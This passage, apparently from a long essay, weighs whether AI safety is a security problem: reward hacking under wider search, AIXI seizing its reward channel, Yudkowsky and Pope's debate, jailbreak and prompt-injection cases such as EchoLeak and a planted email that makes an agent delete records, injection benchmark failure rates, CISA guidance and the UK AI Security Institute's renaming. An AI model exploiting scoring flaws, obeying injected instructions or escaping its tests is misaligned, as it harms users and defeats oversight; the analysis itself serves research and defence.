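Deletion gets the highest score, so the agent chooses it whenever it is available. A flaw that barely affects the engineer's average therefore almost always determines what the agent does.

Engineers can reduce the number of flaws, but more search can cancel the gain. If a new rule removes 99 of every 100 plans that delete the records, one plan in a million still deletes them. A search over 50,000 plans now finds one only about 5% of the time, but a search over five million finds one 99.3% of the time, the same chance the smaller search had before the rule. For rare flaws, the chance is close to 1 − *e*^(−*np*), where *n* is the number of plans searched and *p* is the share with the flaw, so the risk depends on *np*. These figures assume random sampling.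 A system that understood how its rating worked could go straight to a flaw far too rare for sampling to find.

More search is dangerous only if the plans that score highest tend to be ones that exploit a flaw, against the designers' wishes. If a plan's score were unrelated to whether it exploited a flaw, the chosen plan would be no more likely than any other to exploit one, and the risk would stay at 0.01% however many plans the agent compared. If plans that exploited a flaw scored worse than the rest, a longer search would make the agent safer.

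*AI safety mindset*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others last updated in 2017, gives two examples of goals for which they do. The first is the goal of AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximizes the number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the channel and use it to train AIXI. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel. AIXI would then be working as designed, because it has no other goal.

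In the other example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI would do science and create art if its goal was to get better at compressing what its senses recorded. Understanding the world makes data easier to compress, but the AI could do much better by arranging to be sent long encrypted strings of zeros, followed by the key. The strings look random, so they hardly compress until the key arrives, and then they compress to almost nothing.

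Both examples are about idealized maximizers. They prove that fully maximizing a reasonable-sounding goal can be disastrous, but they do not show how close a trained model would come to doing so.

### Fewer assumptions instead of more defences

Yudkowsky divided the security mindset into two skills. He called the easier one "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder skill is designing a system whose safety depends on as few assumptions as possible.

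He explained the difference with a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file, hides the key elsewhere on the computer, and perhaps encrypts and hides that key too. A better designer doesn't store the passwords at all, only a one-way hash of each, which is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file finds nothing that the computer will accept as a password.

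Adding hiding places improves security less than it seems to. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of seven hidden keys. If those chances were independent, the attacker would have a one-in-ten-million chance of finding all seven. But if the attacker also has a 1% chance of finding a bug that lets them read the whole disk, the chance that all seven are found is at least 1%. Extra complexity can even help the attacker. Germany's Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War had a part that sent every letter back through its wheels a second time. Because of this part, which seemed to add protection, no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, and that greatly helped the codebreakers.

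Yudkowsky applied the lesson to an AI that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. When told that an AI was unlikely to gain power that fast, he replied that the designers should not have to guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and pause after a fixed amount until a programmer checks it. It should also use only methods its operators have approved, because a list of banned methods works only if somebody has thought of every dangerous one.

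He went further, arguing that if a system would hurt people once it became powerful enough, its designers have built a search for ways to do so and are relying on it to find none. In his view, they should make sure that no such search ever runs, rather than try to make sure that it fails.

This advice differs from Rescorla's, which was to assume that an agent is malicious and limit the damage it can do. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* attributes to Yudkowsky the view that nobody should build a powerful adversarial optimizer in any context. *AI safety mindset* describes its approach as "not identical" to the security mindset, since an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. The designers treat the AI as an attacker while they look for faults in its goals, so that they never have to fight a real one. The argument supports security specialists' way of thinking much more than their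 tools, few of which help anyone choose an AI's goals.

Existing standards would not be enough either. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the dialogue, the security professional allows that an ordinarily paranoid programmer might manage a simple internet service by looking up the usual defences and using well-checked software, but considers a system so new that its builders must invent their own best practices a much more serious matter. This argument therefore doesn't support the view that AI companies should follow established cybersecurity standards.

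It is also doubtful that this way of thinking belongs to cybersecurity. *AI safety mindset* contrasts security with building bridges. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, but a security engineer needs a design against which every attack will fail:

- Bridge: ∃*d* Stands(*d*)
- Security: ∃*d* ∀*a* Fails(*a*, *d*)

The added "for every" makes security harder to achieve, and harder to confirm because a design that has survived every attack so far may fail against the next one. But the same page describes a similar attitude at NASA, which has no intelligent enemy in space. Its engineers would fix probe software that would crash if seven planets lined up, even though they never expected that to happen during the mission. A system may need to work in every case because an attacker chooses the case, or because, as with a probe, nobody can repair it after launch.

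Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, kept both reasons in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the book's arguments and the replies to them, they compare aligning a superintelligence to three hard engineering problems. When a space probe fails, nobody can reach it to repair it. Nuclear reactors can run away faster than their operators can respond, and the margin between a useful reaction and an explosion is narrow. Computer security has intelligent adversaries who look for flaws. Two of the three comparisons come from safety engineering, so even Yudkowsky and Soares present AI as a problem that resembles security in one respect, not as a branch of it.

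### Pope's case that machine learning is different

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of disaster from AI at about 5%, rejected the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He took the security mindset to mean that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. Some of his objections apply only to that claim, not to Schneier's more modest version, the habit of asking how things fail.

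Pope began with the oddities of machine learning. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and lose little performance. They can fine-tune a model for several tasks separately, record how its weights change each time, and add the changes together to get a model that is good at all of them. Larger models learn faster and are more robust. Cryptography tolerates changes far less well. For example, programmers add random data called a salt to each password before hashing it, and the salt is nearly useless if they add it afterwards. Pope concluded that machine learning, like quantum mechanics, is its own kind of thing, and that intuitions from other fields will mislead people about it.

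These facts are evidence against the idea that any small mistake in training will ruin a model. They are weaker evidence about worst cases, because swapping layers tests whether a model survives a change that nobody selected to cause harm. Pope himself observed that ChatGPT stayed on course in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. A model can therefore be robust on average but fragile in the worst case, which is the combination Yudkowsky warns about.

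Pope next objected that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, does not adapt to defeat its users. Pope therefore argued that a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution.

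He is right that gradient descent does not plot against anyone, but the 99% could mean two different things. If 99 of every 100 training runs produce a model with good values, the developer runs a 1% risk with each model, and reusing the technique does not increase that risk. That would be great progress, although far from Yampolskiy's standard of zero. If instead every run produces a model for which 99% of possible plans are harmless and the harmful ones score best, a model that compares just 500 independently drawn plans has a 99.3% chance of finding a harmful one, even if nothing adapts.

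Gradient descent is also a search for weights that score well, so if the reward is flawed, it can settle on weights that exploit the flaw. Pope responded to a related problem by saying that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this might not be easy, since the reward often comes from a second trained model, and its makers do not know exactly how it behaves.

Pope's best argument is that the attacks come from users rather than from the model itself. Users try to trick ChatGPT, but ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its rules. Pope held that an AI with good values does not need to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, but that does not mean everyone has bad values, and people take care to avoid being tortured. He thought the important question was whether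 a system moves towards or away from the inputs that would break its values. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had instead concluded from human weakness that values alone would never make anyone safe.

Pope's test answers the worst-case argument only if training has already given the system roughly the right values. An agent that wants to keep the customer records, and knows that a certain email could trick it into deleting them, has a reason to leave the email unopened. But an agent that cares only about its score has no reason to avoid deleting the records. Similarly, AIXI would not try to stop itself from seizing its reward channel.

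Writers also disagree about whether training will do so by default. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post by somebody who had worked in computer security since 2000, warns that alignment will not happen by accident, because a system does not acquire security features that nobody designed into it. Pope, by contrast, expected human values to be much easier to instil than an arbitrary goal, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people acting on those values.

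He agreed with Yudkowsky that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, and he wrote that both of them wanted to avoid creating one. But he objected to treating the work as adversarial before such an AI exists, and he thought the task much easier than Yudkowsky did.

### The credit for predicting trouble

A different complaint is about the people who use the mindset. A writer known as lc argued in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* that audiences give too much credit to people who predict change, because they easily remember the times something changed and forget the many times nothing did. In security, likewise, people forget a warning within a few years if the attack never comes, but if it does, whoever gave the warning looks prescient. This rewards people for listing everything that could conceivably go wrong. The title uses a hacker slogan in which "POC"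 stands for proof of concept. Under this approach, people earn recognition only once they have demonstrated a failure, ideally in a real product and at least in a toy program.

Because people remember some warnings more readily than others, a long list of possible failures is poor evidence that failure is likely, though any particular warning may still be true. Muehlhauser's advice to think in probabilities supports the same conclusion.

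MIRI had a version of the rule that lc wanted. According to *AI safety mindset*, new researchers there had to write a short program that would do something useful on an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. If they couldn't, they had to write one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would actually do. The page also recommends asking self-described AI safety experts which flaws they have found in other people's proposals. This discourages vague warnings, since anyone can check a claim about a fully specified program. But a flaw in a fully specified program like AIXI, which needs unlimited computing power, may not appear in a model that engineers can build.

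Critics of the 2025 book made a similar point. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book relies on stories and analogies instead of evidence, and that its claims about superintelligence cannot be tested. A review in Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is.

### Evidence from trained models

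Researchers could test some of this disagreement by having a model produce 1, 100 or 10,000 answers to the same task, picking the answer with the highest automatic score, and asking people whether it does what the task was for. If the top-scoring answer exploits a flaw in the scoring more often as the number of answers grows, then exploiting flaws earns high scores, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. If the rate stays level or falls, more search is doing no harm. Developers have already seen trained models exploit flaws in their scoring, so the important question now is how the rate changes with more search and with better models.

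Pope's point that larger models are more robust needs the same kind of measurement, because the risk depends on the product of *n* and *p* and shrinks only if *p* falls faster than *n* grows. If the share of flawed plans is a tenth as large in a new model, but the model compares a hundred times as many plans, it will meet ten times as many flawed plans on average.

His own test would also be informative. Researchers could give an agent a chance to switch off the check that scores its work, without telling it whether to do so. The result would support Pope if the agent reported the weakness and Yudkowsky if the agent used it. Agents would make a better trial than the chatbots Pope drew on in 2023, because agents can act, and he acknowledged that the chatbots could not yet do anything to protect themselves from attack.

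Yudkowsky and Soares discount good results because, they argue, no test run while an AI is too weak to be dangerous can fully show how it will behave once it is strong enough that a failure would be final. *IABIED Book Review* found the good behaviour of current language models compelling evidence but said that aligning a superintelligence might be vastly harder, and it slightly favoured the book's side without being sure. The gap between the two stages limits what any single test can show, but some results are still more informative than others. If flaws became rarer faster than search grew over several generations of models, the worst-case argument would be much weaker. If exploits became more common with each generation, Pope would have to explain why the trend should stop.

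## Attacks on language models and the argument that AI is software, 2022–2025

Anyone with an account could check Pope's remark that ChatGPT behaved well in most conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and users soon began trying to get round the limits that the company had trained into it. Until then, the case for treating AI safety as a security matter had relied heavily on imagined superintelligences. Its proponents could now point to real people attacking a safety measure.

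### How a safety property became a security property

Developers set a chatbot's limits mainly through further training. They collect examples of requests it should refuse and adjust the model until it is less likely to comply with them. Many also filter the model's inputs and outputs. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the training as minimizing the average loss over a fixed set of examples. They credit it with reducing accidental harm, but a determined person will keep trying different wordings after the model refuses.

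A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions against the wishes of its user or operator. The threat models differ because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection, such as the email that made an agent delete a customer database.

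Some critics argued that jailbreaks were harmless because the bomb-making instructions people tricked chatbots into giving were too naive and impractical to put anyone in more danger. Qi and colleagues replied that, from a security perspective, the guardrail is itself something to protect, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the answer contains. They thought it wise to study guardrails this way while the stakes were moderate, because more capable models would give more dangerous answers.

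The same disagreement came up in 2026, when a researcher presented apparent jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic answered that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic's answer addressed the harm but left open whether the guardrail had held.

Qi and colleagues' view gives security specialists a clear task, but it defines security failures separately from harm. If a company forbids its chatbot to discuss a competitor's products and a customer gets it to do so, the guardrail has failed, but nobody is worse off except perhaps the company. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice unprompted to an honest patient has broken no guardrail if its developers never thought to build one. Jailbreaks therefore made security methods applicable to one part of AI safety,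 the part that depends on a model's refusals holding up under pressure.

### CISA's argument

In August 2023, Lai and Spring, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that the subject needed less mystery. They reasoned that AI is a type of software, that all software must be secure by design, and that AI must therefore be too. A product is secure by design if its manufacturer treats customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life. Customers should be able to use it safely out of the box, at little or no extra cost.

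In October 2023, CISA and its partner agencies extended their secure-by-design guidance to manufacturers of AI systems and models (CISA, 2023). In December, CISA requested public comment on the guidance in a Federal Register (2023) notice that set out three principles: manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security, be radically transparent and accountable, and make security a matter for senior leaders. The agency said AI had to follow all three because "AI is software" (quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Wants Feedback on Secure by Design Guidelines*).

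The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that AI needs good security. Lai and Spring left the debate about safe and fair AI to others and said that AI must be secure by design however that debate is resolved. They did not claim that good security would make AI safe. Their position is a version of the method claim limited to security, with the added suggestion that other safeguards depend on security.

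Lai and Spring wanted AI developers to adopt CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) for disclosing flaws. A CVE gives a publicly known flaw a single identifier, so that everyone who uses the affected product can find out about it and check for a fix. They also wanted software bills of materials, which list what a product contains, to include models and the data and other components that models depend on. If somebody discovers that a widely used dataset has been poisoned, a hospital can use such a list to check whether its diagnostic software depends on that dataset.

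CVEs have proved workable for products built around a model. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data by indirect prompt injection without any action by the user, received the number CVE-2025-32711. CVEs fit a model's trained behaviour less well. A CVE entry normally lets users check which versions have the flaw and whether an update removes it, but retraining may only reduce a flaw, for example by cutting a jailbreak's success rate from 30% to 1%.

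Lai and Spring also wanted AI companies to handle incidents using the software industry's existing practices. CISA later published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for the voluntary sharing of information about incidents and vulnerabilities. The planted email would be worth sharing this way, since other companies' agents may receive the same one. Other companies would find it just as useful to hear about an agent that deletes records to raise its score, but a scheme built around cyberattacks gives a company less reason to report that behavior.

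Spring and Bawa argued in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the agency in November 2024, that red teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make a system fail, is one part of AI testing, which must itself be part of ordinary software testing. Software engineers had more than four decades of experience with such testing, and Spring and Bawa did not want AI specialists to reinvent it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise argued that red teaming is only a small part of the tools needed, and that it should examine a system's governance and earliest design assumptions as well as the finished model.

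Spring and Bawa's main historical example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The case is good evidence that software endangered people before AI did, but nobody attacked the machine. If the accident is a precedent for AI safety, then AI safety belongs with software safety, which is separate from cybersecurity and older than most of it. The claim that AI is software supports treating AI safety as a branch of software engineering at least as well as it supports treating it as a branch of cybersecurity.

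Lai and Spring admitted that some problems peculiar to AI, such as altered images that make a car's software misread the road, would remain after developers had adopted standard practices. They considered these problems important mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break in through an ordinary flaw doesn't need to fool the model. Those priorities were sensible for an image classifier inside a poorly defended system. They suit agents less well, because an attacker can manipulate many agents by sending an email, without breaking into anything.

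### The Future of Life Institute's reply

In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, answered CISA's request with its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software*. The institute accepted the premise that AI is software but argued that some of AI's security problems lie outside CISA's principles or require a new reading of them. It also complained that AI specialists often borrow terms from cybersecurity and safety engineering in ways that lead to misunderstanding, and asked CISA to support standard definitions of words such as "audit" and "safety requirement".

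Several of its proposals went well beyond software security. The institute wanted developers to register large training runs, to obtain a licence based on independent audits before releasing potentially dangerous systems, and to face strict liability when those systems cause harm. It connected these proposals to CISA's principle that manufacturers should be accountable for their products. However, licensing requires a law, and classifying AI as software is a weak argument for such a law because most software needs no licence.

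The technical proposal was an extreme form of "secure by design". It drew on a 2023 paper in which Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Steve Omohundro described "provably safe" systems. Each program would come with a mathematical proof that running it meets a formal specification, and the hardware would check the proof and be physically unable to run a program without a valid one. AI would find the proofs, including those too complex for people. A master rule at the top of a hierarchy of rules might encode basic human values, and every other rule would have to be consistent with them.

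Such hardware would be a remarkable security mechanism because an agent could not talk or trick its way past it. But somebody would have to write the specification, and a system can provably meet a bad one. Russell and colleagues' vacuum cleaner, which dumped its dirt in order to collect it again, could have carried a valid proof that it maximized the amount of dirt collected. A formal statement of basic human values is much harder to get right than a rule about a clean floor, so at its highest level the proposal still faces the problem of alignment.

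### Both disciplines, or security first?

Qi and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the words "safety" and "security" had practical consequences. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded that research separately. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices, but it had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. In a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's language models, Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security.

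Qi and colleagues also noted that authors disagreed about which field contained the other. Some in the security community defined AI security as a superset of AI safety (the subset claim), while some safety researchers listed many security problems as part of safety. Qi and colleagues did not try to settle this, but they wanted anyone managing AI risk to name both safety and security goals explicitly, so that neither would be left out because of a misunderstanding.

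Their reason for keeping the disciplines apart is that good work in one can be bad work in the other. Safety work mostly tries to lower the average loss, while security work tries to lower the largest loss an attacker can cause. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, makes the model more robust in the worst case, but researchers have found that it can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. For a system that reads X-rays and that few people want to attack, the lost accuracy could matter more than the added robustness. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify text as machine-written, help in ordinary use but fail against a determined attacker, who can rewrite the text to remove them. Most people won't bother, so readers can still recognize much of the machine-written text.

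Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, also distinguished the two fields but put security before safety, which includes transparency, accountability and alignment with human values. Continuous improvement of both comes third. The work is a survey and position paper with no experiments, so its ranking depends on the argument that an attacker can undo any safety measure that rests on an insecure system.

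That argument is strong in some cases. If somebody poisons the training data, the developer may carefully align a model that contains a hidden fault. The Future of Life Institute similarly argued that anyone who steals an advanced model's weights, the numbers that training produced, could fairly easily remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues agreed that security can be a precondition for safety.

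Security can be a precondition for safety without having to come first, however, and it is never sufficient for safety. Qi and colleagues themselves give evidence that guardrails still prevent accidents even when determined attackers can bypass them, so developers benefit from guardrails before security is complete. Nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to attack, so anyone who waited for that before working on safety would wait indefinitely. Tallam's first phase also includes adversarial training, which may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

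Security can also protect a faulty objective. If an agent deletes a database to improve its score, a tamper-proof copy of its objective only preserves the fault. Security also depends on safety, since an agent with access to a company's systems is well placed to weaken their defences. Tallam's layers are better understood as a reminder that safety measures need protection than as the order in which to do the work.

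### What counts as a fix

The fields differ most sharply in how reliable a fix must be. Martin Alderson drew this contrast in a blog post after AI models had broken out of their test environments in 2026. He used "AI safety" narrowly, to mean the training and filters that make a model refuse bad requests, and observed that they work only some of the time. In security, he wrote, "a fix has to be complete". The patch for a known flaw has to work every time, even though nobody claims that the whole system is perfectly secure.

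His example was SQL injection, an attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type something that the database will treat as part of the command. The fix is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Alderson said that a fix that worked 99.99% of the time would count as a vulnerability.

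Prompt injection resembles this attack, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that it might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the NCSC warned against the comparison because language models do not enforce any real separation between instructions and data, as TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports. An agent reads its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and engineers have no separate channel for the email. Training only makes the agent less likely to follow instructions in the email.

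Spring and Bawa would object that Alderson idealizes ordinary software, which they called "fundamentally probabilistic". They cited race conditions, which may appear in one run and not the next, and Rice's theorem, that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, as the developers of seL4 did, and a programmer can remove a race condition by forcing the two operations into the right order.

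A better objection comes from CISA's request for comments, which named SQL injection among the flaws that keep recurring although effective remedies have existed for years or even decades. The remedy for SQL injection works every time in a program that uses it, but many programmers don't use it. So Alderson's standard is right for a single control but is little help in judging how often whole systems fail.

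Security specialists also accept a chance of failure when they can put a firm limit on it. A computer that had guessed a billion keys a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in a hundred billion of finding a given 128-bit secret key. Cryptographers can calculate these odds in advance for any attacker who has to guess, however clever. Testers can only measure a trained model's failure rate, and the result holds only for the attacks they tried. This difference matters more than whether the failure rate is exactly zero.

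The security field's practical answer is to stop relying on the model. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to put fixed safeguards around them that limit what the system can do, regardless of the model's output. One such approach is Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as controlling the flow of information to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically.

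One simple rule of this kind would revoke an agent's permission to delete records as soon as it reads anything from outside the company. This meets Alderson's standard because the planted email can't cause a deletion, however persuasive it is. But the rule doesn't prevent deletions that no attacker caused. An agent that has read no outside material keeps its permission, and may still delete the records because it misread its task or because deleting them would raise its score.

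### How often the best models fail

Alderson's figures came from a chart posted by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote that "we have largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". The best model on the chart, Claude Opus 5, failed 2% of the time when an attacker had 15 attempts. Alderson estimated that an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average to succeed. He thought this was far too few. He pointed out that chip makers and others had redesigned their products in response to an attack on AES encryption that needed hundreds of millions of measurements.

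The 2% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July. The test grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* by the security company Gray Swan. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. Gray Swan then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. For its test, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

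If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 2% chance of success within 15 attempts implies a rate of about 0.13% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 515 attempts and would need about 743 on average. Alderson's figure of 500 is close to the number needed for even odds. It would be the average if the success rate were 0.2%, the rate Anthropic measured for a single attempt.

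These two rates disagree because the assumptions are false. At 0.2% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, and the measured figure is 2%. The gap is wider for other models:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
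| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 are from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported, so they are not comparable with the rest. But here too, repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if the attempts were independent, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, every attack might work in 2% of situations and no attack in the rest. The success rate would then be 2% after one attempt or a thousand. An average number of attempts would be of little use, since some companies would be safe and others would lose their data on the first try.

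Failures appeared to cluster this way in Anthropic's tests of coding agents. An automated attacker that had refined its attacks on earlier models made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, Opus 5 failed in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 of 8,000. If it had been equally likely to fail on every attempt, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one failure, but only 13 did. A safeguard that checks incoming material for planted instructions reduced the failure rate to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with failures to four.

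Other considerations suggest that the benchmark understates the risk. Its attacks date from the first quarter of 2026, before Opus 5 came out, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August, so people have gone on finding new attacks. Anyone who finds an attack that works can also put it on a public web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it, without starting again for each victim. On the other hand, real attackers seldom know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated failures may expose them.

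Progress has nevertheless been quick. Anthropic reported that an attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a web browser 8.0% of the time, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, up to about 2.3% of real situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concluded that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers doubted that general prevention is impossible and suggested that a different model architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

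Figures from different developers are hard to compare. VentureBeat found early in 2026 that Anthropic had published how the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 rose as attempts increased from one to 200, while OpenAI and Google had published nothing equivalent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Many older tests have also become too easy, so OpenAI trained its own automated attacker, as it explained in *GPT-Red* (2026). In October 2026 the company reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which are hidden in the outside material that agents have to read to be useful, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The model therefore failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks and once in 35 indirect ones.

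## The UK renames its AI Safety Institute, February 2025

In a speech on 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of his department, the AI Security Institute. Every AI model that the institute's scientists had tested by then was vulnerable to attacks that evade its safeguards, according to the published speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. These attacks, known as jailbreaks, were a good reason to use security methods in AI safety, but attackers had never been AISI's only concern.

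### AISI's original remit

The organization had already changed its name twice. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that it began in 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to build British capabilities and encourage the use of reliable AI. In June, Rishi Sunak's government shifted the taskforce's focus to safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence, to lead it. It then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit ended.

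The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI the mission of minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". An advance can be a nasty surprise whether or not anybody means harm. The government put both safety and security in scope and listed four areas that the first evaluations would probably cover:

- Dual-use capabilities: whether AI could help people commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale.
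- Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- System safety and security: how well a model's safeguards, and the protection of its weights, withstand people determined to get past them.
- Loss of control: whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

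The work on dual-use capabilities and system security mostly concerned people who might misuse or attack AI. But a model that is biased or escapes its operators' control can do harm even if nobody misuses or attacks it. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

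AISI was to test models and publish research. It would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe or decide which models companies could release. Ministers said a state body should do the testing because developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. National security was therefore part of the case for AISI from the beginning.

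*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no legislation created AISI. Ministers had set it up themselves, so a later minister could change its name and priorities without a vote in Parliament.

### The announcement in Munich

Kyle spoke a few days after an international AI summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain both refused to sign the main declaration. Axios (2025), which reported the coming name change on 13 February, quoted US Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government gave different reasons for refusing. It complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and Kyle said that the declaration did not address his national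 security concerns.

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release of 14 February, announced the practical changes. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and the government already planned to outlaw AI tools optimized for that purpose. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help AISI assess the risks of advanced models. AISI would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and draw on the expertise of the NCSC.

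In Munich, Kyle added that he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but would not discuss them publicly.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, which AISI was already working with on safety research. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed the day before, is mainly about using AI to help people find government information and services online. It also commits both sides to continue their research through AISI on the "capabilities and security risks" of AI systems. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding.

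Kyle gave three reasons for the new name. He told the conference that it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, though he offered no evidence of what they expected. In a broadcast interview for Brooksl, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and described AISI's tests of what models could do with chemical, biological and radiological material. He also argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so security and innovation "go hand in hand".

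To show that the dangers were already real, he also gave the example of criminals who had used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call and steal $25 million. He reported that AI models had reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024. Such results are evidence that AISI had important security work to do, even though it produced them under the name AI Safety Institute.

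### Four versions of the change

On 24 February, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. The same day, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made a written statement to Parliament. His accounts agree on most points, but the wording differs on the subjects that mattered most to critics:

| Document | Bias and freedom of speech | AI escaping human control | Continuity |
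|---|---|---|---|
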